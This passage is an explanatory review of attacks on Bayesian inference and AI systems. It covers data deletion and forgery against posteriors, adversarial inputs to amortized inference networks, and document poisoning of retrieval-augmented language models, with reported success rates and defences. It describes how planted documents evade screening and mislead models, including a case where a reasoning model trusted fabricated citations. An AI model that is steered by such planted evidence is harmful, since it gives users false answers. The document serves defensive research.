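People usually care about a posterior because they will act on it. A Bayesian decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is a posterior mean. The attacker can therefore target the decision directly by changing the sign of the difference in expected utility between two actions.

Naveiro and colleagues tried this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes in Minnesota. An imagined regulator must decide whether to order work to lower the radon level in a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the regulator orders it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. Based on the untampered survey, that expected cost was 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. After the attacker deleted seven homes from the survey, none of them in Lake County, it fell to 1,976, so the regulator would do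 nothing.

The attack could affect Lake County from outside because the model shares information between counties. This is standard good practice, since using data from other counties makes the estimate for a county with few measurements more accurate when nobody has tampered with the data. Most of the drop in Lake County's expected cost came from a lower predicted radon level there. The rest came from a smaller estimated spread between individual homes, because a few very high readings account for much of the expected cost. The two homes deleted in Carver County had low radon levels, so an inspector looking for suppressed high readings would have missed them. Removing them raised Carver's own expected cost.

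These numbers come from real datasets but hypothetical attackers with white-box access, who know all the data, the prior, the likelihood and, in the radon case, the regulator's utility function. Few outsiders know that much, but they may not need all of it. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the housing attack with a different prior, the algorithm picked similar records, which suggests that an attacker with plenty of data can use a guessed prior.

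The radon decision was also close beforehand. The expected cost was only 9% above the threshold, and Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County for that reason. Even then, six deletions were not enough. The firmer conclusion about flooding took 13% of the soil samples to undo, against 0.8% of the homes for the radon decision and 0.12% of the businesses for the inconclusive microcredit result. These are different models and sample sizes, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that small attacks mostly work on conclusions that were fragile to begin with. (A defender can use the same influence calculation as an audit, to find out which conclusions are fragile.)

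Removing duplicate records is an obvious but weak countermeasure. Real datasets contain genuine duplicates, so it discards good data, and it does not counter attacks that delete records.

### Allowing for forgery

The town's mistake in the well example was to treat every report as genuine. It could instead allow a 30% chance that any given report is a forgery, and suppose that forgeries always say "clean". A "clean" report can then arise in two ways:

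P("clean" | contaminated) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

P("clean" | not contaminated) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

Each "clean" report now multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.44/0.86, or about 0.51, instead of 0.25. A "contaminated" report still multiplies them by 4, because the forgeries are all "clean" reports. With three "contaminated" and four "clean" reports, the odds are 64 × 0.51⁴, or about 4.4 to 1, which brings the probability back up to 0.81.

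The suspicious calculation can lead the town to close wells needlessly when nobody is cheating. Suppose all four reports are honest, with one reading "contaminated" and three reading "clean". The original calculation gives a 0.06 probability of contamination. The suspicious calculation gives 0.35, because it gives less weight to the three honest "clean" reports. If the town closes a well whenever the probability exceeds 0.3, it will close this one, even though the well is probably clean.

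The correction also depends on guessing which answer the attacker wants. If a rival water company that wants the well shut forges one more "contaminated" report in that last case, the original calculation moves from 0.06 to 0.20. The corrected one moves from 0.35 to 0.68, because it treats every "contaminated" report as certainly genuine. A neutral version, in which forgeries are equally likely to say either thing, avoids this problem but gives only 0.29 for the seven reports in the first attack, because four reports still outnumber three. The town needs to know something about the forger to undo a forgery by reasoning alone.

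None of this helps against deletion either. To guard against it, the town would need a model of which reports should have arrived, such as a list of the laboratories that took samples. If results from three of the listed laboratories were missing, their absence would itself be evidence.

### Several reports from one source

The 30% correction also assumes that each report is false independently of the others. Someone who forges one report will probably forge several, so learning that one is false should make the others from the same source much more suspect. The correction ignores this, so an attacker can get around it by sending more reports. With ten forged "clean" reports instead of three, it gives 0.04.

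Suppose the town knows that the first four reports are genuine and that all the later ones came from a single laboratory. It puts a 30% chance on the laboratory having forged everything it sent. If the laboratory sends k reports and all of them say "clean", the odds of contamination change by a factor of

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ᵏ) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ᵏ)

For three reports this is 0.46, and the probability of contamination is 0.88. For ten reports it is 0.80, and the probability goes *up* to 0.93. Honest tests that are right 80% of the time rarely agree ten times running, so a long unanimous series points towards forgery. Flooding no longer pays. (An attacker who knew the formula could include a "contaminated" report to make the batch look honest, so a careful defender would have to give that trick some probability as well.)

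All this assumes that the town can tell which reports belong together, which may be impossible from the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this in a simple case. Two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the prior is even. If the second report is a copy of the first, the correct posterior is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is about 0.845. The reports look identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

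Bara found that comparing the wording of reports revealed little about how many separate sources they had, even though copies tend to look alike. The test used a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A filter grouped the model's reports by similarity and counted each group once. Changing how the reports were presented changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of separate memos behind them changed it by only 0.04. The filter was responding to style and hardly at all to the source of the information, which is a problem for defenders because style is the easiest thing for a forger to vary.

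Treating such reports as independent can cause large errors, even without an attack. When Bara drew 32 reports from a single memo and pooled them as if they were separate observations, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. A method that accounted for the shared memo produced intervals that did so 85% to 94% of the time.

Counting each source once sounds like the natural fix, but it goes too far when reports from one source contain some separate information. Two tests by the same laboratory might share a faulty instrument and still use different water samples. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports are worth. Each report in their set-up was right 65% of the time, and they varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth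 this many independent ones:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Shao and colleagues then told language models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had been almost exactly right without the instruction. Both followed the instruction, and their typical error rose to about 0.21 in probability. So a rule against repetition defeats an attacker who sends copies from one source, but it also discards honest corroboration. It also counts each new identity the attacker can create as a separate source.

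### Recording claims with their sources

To discount a source, the AI has to know who said what, and the communication acts that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI record this. If a dataset stored "the well is clean" as a fact, a Bayesian reasoner would have to give it a probability of 1, and no later evidence could lower that probability. A record that a laboratory said the well is clean can be true even if the well is contaminated with nitrates.

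Whether the well is clean then becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to infer. The design requires that the candidate explanations for why somebody made a claim always include "the claim is true", though others, such as a faulty instrument or a bribe, can compete with it. The same variable also has to account for what every other source said about the well. If a bribed laboratory would have said "clean" whatever the water was like, its statement is equally likely either way and the posterior doesn't change. This is the forgery calculation from above, but the system can now apply it to each source separately.

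Direct measurements are still treated as plain facts, which is reasonable for a reliable instrument but dangerous if somebody has tampered with it. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks for suspicious observations but don't specify them. The source label may also be false. Bara points out that people who gain from looking independent have a reason to hide or falsify where their information came from. Even truthful labels can't prove independence, because two reports with different listed sources may share an unrecorded cause.

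Labels don't help against selective deletion either, because the surviving records are all true and correctly attributed. The formal model in the Scientist AI paper includes variables for which statements end up in the dataset, so it can represent the possibility that someone chose them with a purpose, but the paper's argument assumes that nobody did.

A system must also use the labels it has. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave small language models reports explicitly labelled as new observations or relays of old ones. After eight relays with no new information, a version of Qwen3-4B with ordinary training on the task had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. Training it specifically to ignore relays cut the drift to 0.09. These tests show that a model can learn to use accurate labels, but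 they did not include any false links between reports.

### Estimating how reliable a source is

Even when the town knows that a laboratory made a claim, it still has to decide how far to believe it. The well example assumed a figure of 80% without giving a basis for it. In practice, someone has to estimate that figure, usually from the source's past record, and the estimate is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues give the exact calculation for a simple case. They first treat every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a source, then update on its c correct and w incorrect past reports. The source's next report multiplies the odds of its claim by (c + 1)/(w + 1). For a laboratory with eight correct results and two errors, the factor is 9/3, or 3. This is less than the 4 implied by its 80% success rate, because ten results are limited evidence of its reliability.

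Uncertainty about the source's reliability also makes its reports dependent, even if each comes from a fresh test. If the laboratory is worse than its record suggests, all three reports are less reliable. A second agreeing report from this laboratory therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.5, and a third by 2.2. Together the three reports multiply the odds by 16.5, compared with 27 if the laboratory's reliability were known to be 75%.

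A source with no record gets a factor of 1/1, so its reports don't change the posterior, however many it sends. This is welcome when a thousand new accounts all report "clean", but it also means that an honest new laboratory's reports have no effect until someone has checked some of its work.

An attacker can respond by earning a good record first. After sixteen correct reports and no errors, a source gets a factor of 17. A single false "clean" could then lower the probability that the well is contaminated from 0.94 to just under one half. The formula assumes that a source is equally reliable on every report, and an attacker deliberately violates that assumption by reporting truthfully until a lie would be useful. This strategy takes time and a fair amount of resources, but each additional honest report increases the effect of the eventual lie.

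A source's reliability also varies with the kind of claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony, notes that this is a basic limitation of giving each source one overall rating. A laboratory may be excellent at testing for nitrates but poor at testing for bacteria, and an attacker could build up a good record on easy claims and then use it to get a false report on a hard one believed. Keeping a separate record for each kind of claim would make this more difficult, but each estimate of reliability would be based on fewer checked reports.

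## Inputs that make a trained network misestimate the posterior

The forged and missing reports in the well example would mislead even an exact reasoner. An amortized inference network adds approximation error, and an attacker with white-box access can search for inputs that make this error large. Often a slight change to the input is enough, one that hardly alters the exact posterior.

### How far a small change can move the estimate

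To run such a search, the attacker needs a number for how much two estimates differ. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions q and q′ over an unknown quantity θ, it is

D(q ‖ q′) = the average of ln(q(θ) / q′(θ)) over values of θ drawn from q

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. For two normal distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ − μ′)² / 2σ².

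Suppose a network estimates the pressure in a pipe from one gauge reading. The gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the engineers have no other information, so the exact posterior is a normal distribution centred on the reading, with the same standard deviation. An attacker shifts the reading by 0.1. If the network has learned the right rule, its estimated mean moves one-for-one with the reading, so it also shifts by 0.1. The KL divergence between its estimates before and after the attack is then 0.1² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.02.

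Now suppose the network's mean has a slope of 30 near this reading. The same shift moves the mean by 3, which is six standard deviations, and the divergence is 3² / (2 × 0.5²) = 18. The network's two estimates barely overlap, although the exact posteriors for the two readings are almost identical.

An engineer would probably notice a slope of 30 with a single gauge, but it is much easier to miss when the input has many numbers. Suppose a network takes 900 readings, and its mean rises by 1 for every unit added to any one of them. If the attacker raises each reading by 0.0033, the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squares) is only 0.1, but the effects add up and the mean moves by 3. Random noise of the same total size mostly cancels out and typically moves the mean by 0.1. The average divergence is therefore 0.02 for random noise and 18 for the targeted change. If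 an exact reasoner averaged the 900 readings, the targeted change would move its mean by 0.0033.

### Attacks on six simulated tasks

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, carried out the founding study of these attacks. Given an input x, their attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise D(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)), with the size of δ at most ε

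The attacker knows the network's weights, so it can calculate which direction raises the divergence fastest. The program took 200 small steps in such directions, always keeping the total change within ε.

The six tasks were a simple linear model, a population of predators and prey, the voltage of a neuron, an epidemic over time, an epidemic spreading across a grid, and images of handwritten digits. For each task, Gloeckler and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 simulations and attacked it on 10,000 new ones. The changes were small. In the digit task, the largest attack had a size of 0.5, compared with a total of about 1.4 for the noise that the simulator itself adds to the 784 pixels of each image.

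Targeted changes raised the divergence more than random noise of the same size did, on every task and at every size tested. The difference was several orders of magnitude on all the tasks except the linear one. That task has only ten numbers per input, so random noise is more likely to fall near the direction that raises the divergence most.

The attacked networks were also overconfident. A region that supposedly holds 90% of the posterior probability should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Under stronger attacks, the networks' estimates concentrated in the wrong place, and such regions contained the true value far less often. A confident wrong answer is worse for the user than a vague one, because a service with a confidence threshold would act on the confident answer.

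### Whether the network or the evidence is at fault

A large divergence doesn't prove that the network made a mistake, because the correct answer might be different for the altered input. Investigators can test for a mistake with a predictive check, in which they draw values of θ from the network's estimate, run the simulator with them, and compare the results with the input. If the estimate is sound, the simulated data should resemble the input. In the neuron task, the altered recording still had a single voltage spike, but simulations based on the network's new estimate had two.

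An operator who has a simulator could run this check on incoming data, but an estimate that is much too narrow, or that leaves out a second good explanation, can still reproduce the input and pass. A failed check also doesn't show whether the network is wrong or the simulator could never have produced such data.

Gloeckler and colleagues compared the networks with the exact posterior, or a close MCMC approximation to it, on the four tasks where they could calculate one. On the digit images, the attack barely changed the exact posterior but moved the network's estimate a long way. The predator and prey task gave a similar result. On the epidemic task, the exact posterior also changed substantially. The attack had made infections rise again after the epidemic had almost ended, which cannot happen in the simulator. Part of the shift in the network's estimates on that task therefore came from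 false evidence, although they were still often far from the exact posterior.

Some of the most vulnerable inputs came from parts of the prior that were well covered in training. This is some evidence against the idea that networks fail only on unfamiliar data, although a slightly altered familiar input may itself be unlike anything in training. Networks of different designs also tended to be weakest on different inputs, which suggests that the attacks exploit the particular network as well as the simulator.

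On the linear task, networks trained on 1,000 simulations could be extremely fragile, but with 100,000, the attacks shifted most networks' estimates only about as far as they would have shifted the exact posterior. On the harder tasks, 100,000 simulations were not enough to make the networks this robust.

### The Fisher-information penalty

For a small input change δ, the divergence is roughly ½ × I × δ², where I is the Fisher information of the estimate with respect to the input. It measures how sharply the estimated distribution responds to changes in the input. In the gauge example, I is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is 4 for a slope of 1 and 3,600 for a slope of 30. The formula gives the same divergences of 0.02 and 18. When the input has many numbers, I is a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most damaging direction.

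Gloeckler and colleagues used this to make networks more robust without generating any attacks during training. They added a penalty to the training score:

penalty = β × (the average of the trace of I over the training inputs)

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than the largest one, and it is much faster to compute. On the digit task, training took five hours with the exact largest eigenvalue and under two minutes with the approximation. In a comparison across tasks, ordinary training took 60 seconds on average and training with the penalty took 250. Two older defences that generate attacks during training took 770 and 2,790 seconds and gave similar protection.

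The penalty reduces correct slopes as well as harmful ones. In the gauge example, the correct slope of 1 also has positive Fisher information, so the penalty pushes the slope below 1 and widens the estimate. If β is very large, the network ignores its input and returns the prior, so attacks have no effect but the network is no longer useful. At moderate values of β, the networks became far more robust and lost only a little accuracy on clean data. Their estimates were usually too wide, but often still contained the true value under attack. A scientist may accept that trade-off, but a business that sends uncertain cases to staff would have to review more of them.

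The method also worked on a larger model of three nerve cells that control part of a crab's stomach, with 31 unknown parameters. The attacks broke the network's estimates when the penalty was not used, but with the penalty, simulations from the attacked estimates closely matched the recordings. Two simpler defenses, averaging ten networks and adding random noise during training, barely helped on the six original tasks.

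*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals the probability of the data, which is the same for every θ. If this ratio varies with θ when the network's estimate replaces the posterior, the estimate is wrong. Training can therefore penalise the variation on real data, even when nobody knows the right answers. The paper mainly addresses differences between simulations and reality, so its results don't establish how well the method would withstand a deliberate attacker.

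### Why uncertainty estimates do not supply robustness

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over possible weights, given the training data, rather than the one fixed set of weights an ordinary network has. It averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution, and its answer is uncertain if they disagree. This built-in measure of uncertainty might be expected to lower the network's confidence on odd inputs, and several research groups had reported that it made Bayesian networks naturally resistant to attack.

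Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that Bayesian neural networks did not resist adversarial attacks. They approximated the posterior most carefully with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that many researchers regard as the gold standard for this problem. The resulting network recognised 99.26% of handwritten digits correctly. When an attacker with white-box access could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 0.57%, below the 10% that guessing would achieve. An ordinary network fell from 99.34% to 1.10% under the same attack.

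The earlier reports of resistance resulted from programming errors. For example, one pair of papers had reported 97% accuracy under attack, but their code calculated the attack's direction incorrectly, and numerical overflow often left the attack with no direction to follow. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, accuracy was 2.19%. Because a badly built attack makes any defence look strong, a claim of robustness is only reliable if the attack used to test it was built well.

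The uncertainty estimates also failed as a way to detect attacks. The researchers mixed clean and attacked digits in equal numbers, rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%. Against an attack designed to cause confident mistakes, the three Bayesian methods that need less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2%, slightly better than random, but only 41.3% on images of clothing.

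Even attacks designed only to reduce accuracy often produced confident mistakes. A plausible explanation is that the posterior over weights describes which networks fit the clean training images. If nearly all of those networks share a weakness, they give the same wrong answer, which looks like confidence. Exact inference about the weights doesn't remove a weakness that the training data never exposed.

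Attackers can also target a network's uncertainty directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to unfamiliar images made a Bayesian network almost as certain about them as about familiar ones. Making the network falsely certain was harder than making it falsely uncertain.

### Contaminated training data and limits on outliers

Designers can also put bad data into the training set so that the network learns from it. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) does this for a model of fast decisions. One of the model's parameters is the time a person spends on things other than deciding, such as pressing the button. This time has to be shorter than the fastest reaction in the data, so one accidental early press can distort the whole estimate.

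During training, Wu and colleagues replaced a small share of the simulated observations with random ones. Drawing these from a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, worked best. The trained network then limited how far an outlier could move its estimate. It also had a much higher breakdown point, which is the share of the data that someone must corrupt to make the estimate worthless. In effect, the network learns the posterior of a model that includes contamination, much as the town allowed for forged reports. Like the town, the network's designers have to guess what the bad data will look like.

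This method has only experimental support. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, add a mathematical guarantee. They first train a network to estimate the likelihood. They then replace the usual Bayesian update with one that gives each observation a weight based on its distance d from the centre of the data:

w = 1 / (1 + d²)

Bharti and colleagues' method measures distance using estimates of centre and spread that outliers can't easily distort. An observation ten units away has a weight of about 0.01, and the update uses the square of the weight, so the observation has almost no influence. They prove that a small contamination can have an unlimited effect on a standard update that uses the network's likelihood, but only a bounded effect under their method.

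In one test, about 10 of 100 observations were moved far to one side, and the experiment was repeated 20 times. The 95% regions from the standard method never contained the true parameters, while those from the new method always did. Correct 95% regions would contain the true parameters in all 20 runs about a third of the time, so this result doesn't show that the new method's regions were too wide. The fastest version of the new method took about five seconds per dataset, compared with 36 seconds for the standard method. Some rival methods had smaller average errors, but one of these never included the true parameters in its 95% region.

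The guarantee covers outliers, so it is less useful against a careful attacker. Suppose someone shifts all 100 measurements of a quantity by a tenth of their standard deviation. None becomes an outlier, so each keeps nearly its full weight, but the estimated mean moves by about one posterior standard deviation. Even with outliers, the bound doesn't ensure that the damage is small. The result is also no longer the Bayesian posterior, although it should be close to the right answer when the data are clean.

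Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, propose a fix for networks already in use. Many inference networks first compress the data into a few summary numbers. Without changing the network, Khoo and colleagues adjust these numbers for each new dataset, choosing the summary whose predicted data best match the observations. They prove robustness guarantees for the method, which adds little computing time.

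Some much simpler models have guarantees against an attacker who slightly changes every input. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) study models whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. For these models, the worst change of size δ adds exactly δ times the length of the weight vector to the prediction error. If the length is 30 and the change is 0.1, the error grows by 3, as in the gauge example. Sabanayagam and colleagues build this worst case into the likelihood and derive a bound on the expected loss under attack, but no such formula for the worst case exists for a deep network.

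### The attacker inside the likelihood

A defender can instead treat the attacker as one more uncertain part of the model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, assume that a clean input x existed but that the system received an altered version x′. They describe the attacker by a probability p(x′ | x), the chance of turning x into x′. At prediction time, the system works backwards from x′ to the possible clean inputs and averages its answers over them. Leaving out the uncertainty about the network's weights, the calculation is

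p(y | x′) ≈ Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ) p(x′ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ p(x′ | xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are stored training examples. Suppose that only two stored images could plausibly lie behind a received image, a clear 1 and a clear 7. The attacker would turn the 1 into the received image with probability 0.2, and the 7 with probability 0.05. The answer is then 1 with probability 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, even if the received image on its own would make the network answer 7.

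Arce and colleagues also tried a less computationally demanding version that trains the network on randomly varied attacks. They tested both versions on handwritten digits, using Bayesian networks and white-box attacks. The log penalty in the table is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right digit, so lower is better.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Log penalty, clean |
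|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Standard training on attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Working backwards at prediction time | 89% | 81% | 3.46 |

Working backwards kept the most accuracy under this attack, but its probabilities were poor. The resulting model was right 89% of the time yet had a log penalty of 3.46, so it must have assigned some wrong answers a probability close to 1. This makes it a bad choice for a service that relies on a confidence threshold. Training on a mixture of attacks looks like the better compromise, since it did not hurt performance on clean images and kept the probabilities reasonable.

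The prediction-time method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to keep the whole training set available and compare every input with it. Many realistic attacks can be simulated, but nobody can calculate p(x′ | x) for them. The results also depend on how closely the assumed attacker resembles the real one. Feng and colleagues recommend testing defences with attacks designed for the whole system, including the defence.

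### From small scientific models to language models

Nearly all of these results come from small networks whose inputs were measurements or small images. Some of the networks took only minutes to train. The results are good evidence about the scientific tools these networks resemble, but less direct evidence about a language model that reads e-mails or a predictor like the Scientist AI.

Text is different because an attacker can't change a word by 0.1. Instead of following slopes, the attacker has to search over whole words or characters, which is usually harder. Small changes are also harder to define, since inserting the single word "not" into a laboratory report ought to change the posterior. It is therefore difficult to separate a misled network from false evidence as cleanly as in the digit experiments.

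Investigators also lack the tools that settled the question for the small models. They have no exact posterior, and no simulator of e-mails whose output they could check against the input. The closest substitute is a consistency test such as JevBench, where the models' answers shifted with the wording.

The defences may transfer to language models less well than the weakness does. A penalty that quadruples training time is practical for a network that trains in a minute, but probably not for a large language model. The method of Bharti and colleagues assumes continuous data and doesn't directly handle text. Keeping a language model's entire training set available for every query is also unrealistic. Training on varied attacks faces the fewest obstacles, since it needs only examples of altered inputs, but it offers no guarantee.

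Tabular foundation models are large pretrained networks that receive a table of labelled rows with each query and predict the label of a new row without further training, much as a language model uses the documents it is given. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports an attack, built on another model, that cut TabPFNv2's accuracy on a set of loan records from 59.6% to 9.9% by altering the row to be labelled. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also considers an attacker who alters nothing and only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model receives. Like the deletion of reports about the well, this leaves no forged record to find.

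## Planted documents in the collections an AI reads

Many question-answering AIs look up their evidence in a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, a medical library or the public web. An outsider can influence the answers by getting a false document into the collection, often without querying the AI.

### Selection and acceptance

Engineers call this set-up retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, the system indexes the collection by using a neural network to convert each document, or each passage of a long one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar subjects get similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and scores every document by how similar its embedding is to the question's. It then passes the highest-scoring documents, often five, to a language model, which writes an answer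 based on them.

A planted document therefore has to get through two stages:

P(false answer) = P(selected) × P(answer follows the planted document | selected)

Suppose a town's AI answers residents' questions from 40,000 council records, and someone adds a false report that a contaminated well is clean. If the search selects the report for 75% of questions about the well, and the AI repeats its claim in 80% of those cases, then 60% of those questions will get the false answer. The search's similarity score doesn't prevent this, because it measures only what a document is about.

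### Attackers' knowledge, access and goals

An attacker who knows the question in advance can write a document to match it, but otherwise the document has to be one that the search will select for many different wordings. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers published up to the end of April 2026. Of its 64 attack papers, 31 covered attacks on questions that nobody could list in advance or open-ended attempts to extract unknown documents, compared with only 2 of its 56 defence papers.

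*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask but can alter each question on its way to the system and plant a few passages. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time on average, but that rate is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can only add documents would do.

Most of the surveyed attacks that tamper with a collection add documents to it, and a few edit existing ones. Editing should be easier, because the altered document keeps roughly the same place in the search results and the original is no longer there to contradict it. Deleting genuine documents also removes the contradiction. Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on who is allowed to write to the collection.

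Xu and colleagues sort attackers' goals into wrong answers, refusals and leaks. Wrong answers include shifts in a system's stance on a whole topic. To cause refusals, an attacker plants text that makes the model decline legitimate questions. Leaks expose private documents from the collection. Planting matters less for leaks because attackers mostly cause them by asking questions.

The survey also found that 42 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks that begin by tampering with the collection, but only four of the 56 defence papers cover defences that work at that stage. Most defences start working after the false document is in the index.

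### One planted document and unknown questions

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested an attacker who could add only one document and knew nothing about the users' questions, the search network, the language model or the rest of the collection. But the attacker had a copy of the genuine document that contained the right answer, and used other models as stand-ins while writing the false version.

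The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, covering biomedical papers (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe). In each trial they added one planted document, asked a real question that the attacker had not seen, and then removed the document. The search selected five documents, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answer. The published success rates count only the trials in which the search selected the planted document, so the last column multiplies each success rate by the share of trials in which that happened.

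| Collection | Documents | Planted document selected | False answer when selected | False answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 40,100 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA | 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe | 3,110 | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

These are high rates for one document among thousands. The overall rate fell to between 16% and 19% when a single planted document had to falsify every important fact in the original. An attacker who started from a paraphrase of the original got an overall rate of about 52% on BioASQ, compared with 59% for one who had the exact text.

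The collections also favoured the attacker because each question had only one document with the right answer. When Chen and colleagues added four more correct documents to BioASQ, the rate of false answers among selected cases fell from 78% to 63%. The difference suggests roughly how much an attacker could gain by deleting correct documents as well as planting a false one.

GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly small model, so a stronger one might resist better. Chen and colleagues tried two cases with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, giving it the planted page directly instead of relying on search. In one, Reuters had reported five injured passengers in a plane crash, while the planted page reported two injured pedestrians and nobody hurt on board. The model mentioned the conflict but favoured the planted page, which cited nonexistent official bulletins, and explained the Reuters figure as an early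 account. Two chosen examples can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that better reasoning doesn't help much if the model never checks whether a cited source exists.

### Known questions and very small collections

An attacker who knows the question should do better. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxicRAG* on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three standard question sets. The attacker could add one document per question, but couldn't edit or delete anything and had no access to the system's models.

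| Question set | Genuine passages indexed | Planted documents | Full collection | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 2.7 million | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 5.2 million | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 8.8 million | 61–63% |

Lu and colleagues indexed only a tiny part of each full collection and put all 100 planted documents into the same index. Planted text therefore made up nearly half of the Natural Questions index and a third of the HotpotQA index. For Natural Questions, on average more than two of the five selected passages were planted, some of them written for other questions. The MS-MARCO result, where about 1% of the index was planted, is the lowest and probably the best guide to a real system. Even that index had only 9,139 passages, far fewer than the full collection's 8.8 million, and the researchers say their figures don't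 describe the full collections.

A comparison of ToxicRAG with an older attack, PoisonedRAG, shows that an attack whose documents more often rank first in search doesn't necessarily produce more false answers. On Natural Questions, a PoisonedRAG document was the top search result for 90% of questions, but the attack produced the false answer for only 30% to 46%. A ToxicRAG document was the top result for just 47%, but the attack produced the false answer for at least 86%. A defender who monitors only the top of the search results could easily misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

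PoisonedRAG normally plants five documents per question, and Xu and colleagues report that this version succeeds 97% of the time on Natural Questions. The models and indexes differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that planting several documents can make up for each one being less persuasive.

### Screening and filtering

The obvious defence is to check each document before it enters the collection. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o mini whether individual documents were attacks. It caught every document from two older methods that produce garbled text, but only 2.6% of the MIRAGE documents. It flagged no genuine documents and needed only one model call per document. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text had the same weakness, because the MIRAGE documents read like ordinary prose.

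A fluent false document may contain nothing suspicious when screened on its own. Comparing it with the rest of the collection might reveal a contradiction, but a genuine correction to an outdated document would be flagged for the same reason.

Other simple defences also had little effect. The false-answer rate among selected BioASQ cases was 78% with no defence. Rewording the question lowered it to 75%, rewording the selected documents to 74%, and warning the model about suspicious documents to 73%.

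Filtering the passages after the search looks much better on paper. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG passages are unusually dense in words related to the question and its answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, uses a small language model to draft an answer from each passage, measures this density, and removes passages above a threshold. These are the results with GPT-3.5:

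| Question set | Attacker's answer, no filter | Attacker's answer, filter | Attacker's answer, no attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94% | 8.2% | 8% | 3.2 points |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 9% | 6% | 3.9 points |
| Natural Questions | 88% | 3% | 1% | 7.5 points |

The fourth column matters because models sometimes give the attacker's chosen answer by mistake even when nobody has planted anything. After filtering, models mostly gave that answer about as often as they did without an attack, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The last column compares accuracy with that of an unattacked system without a filter. A second version of the filter, which combined several statistical signals, lost only 0.8 to 2 points of accuracy. Both versions need an extra run of the small model for every passage they check.

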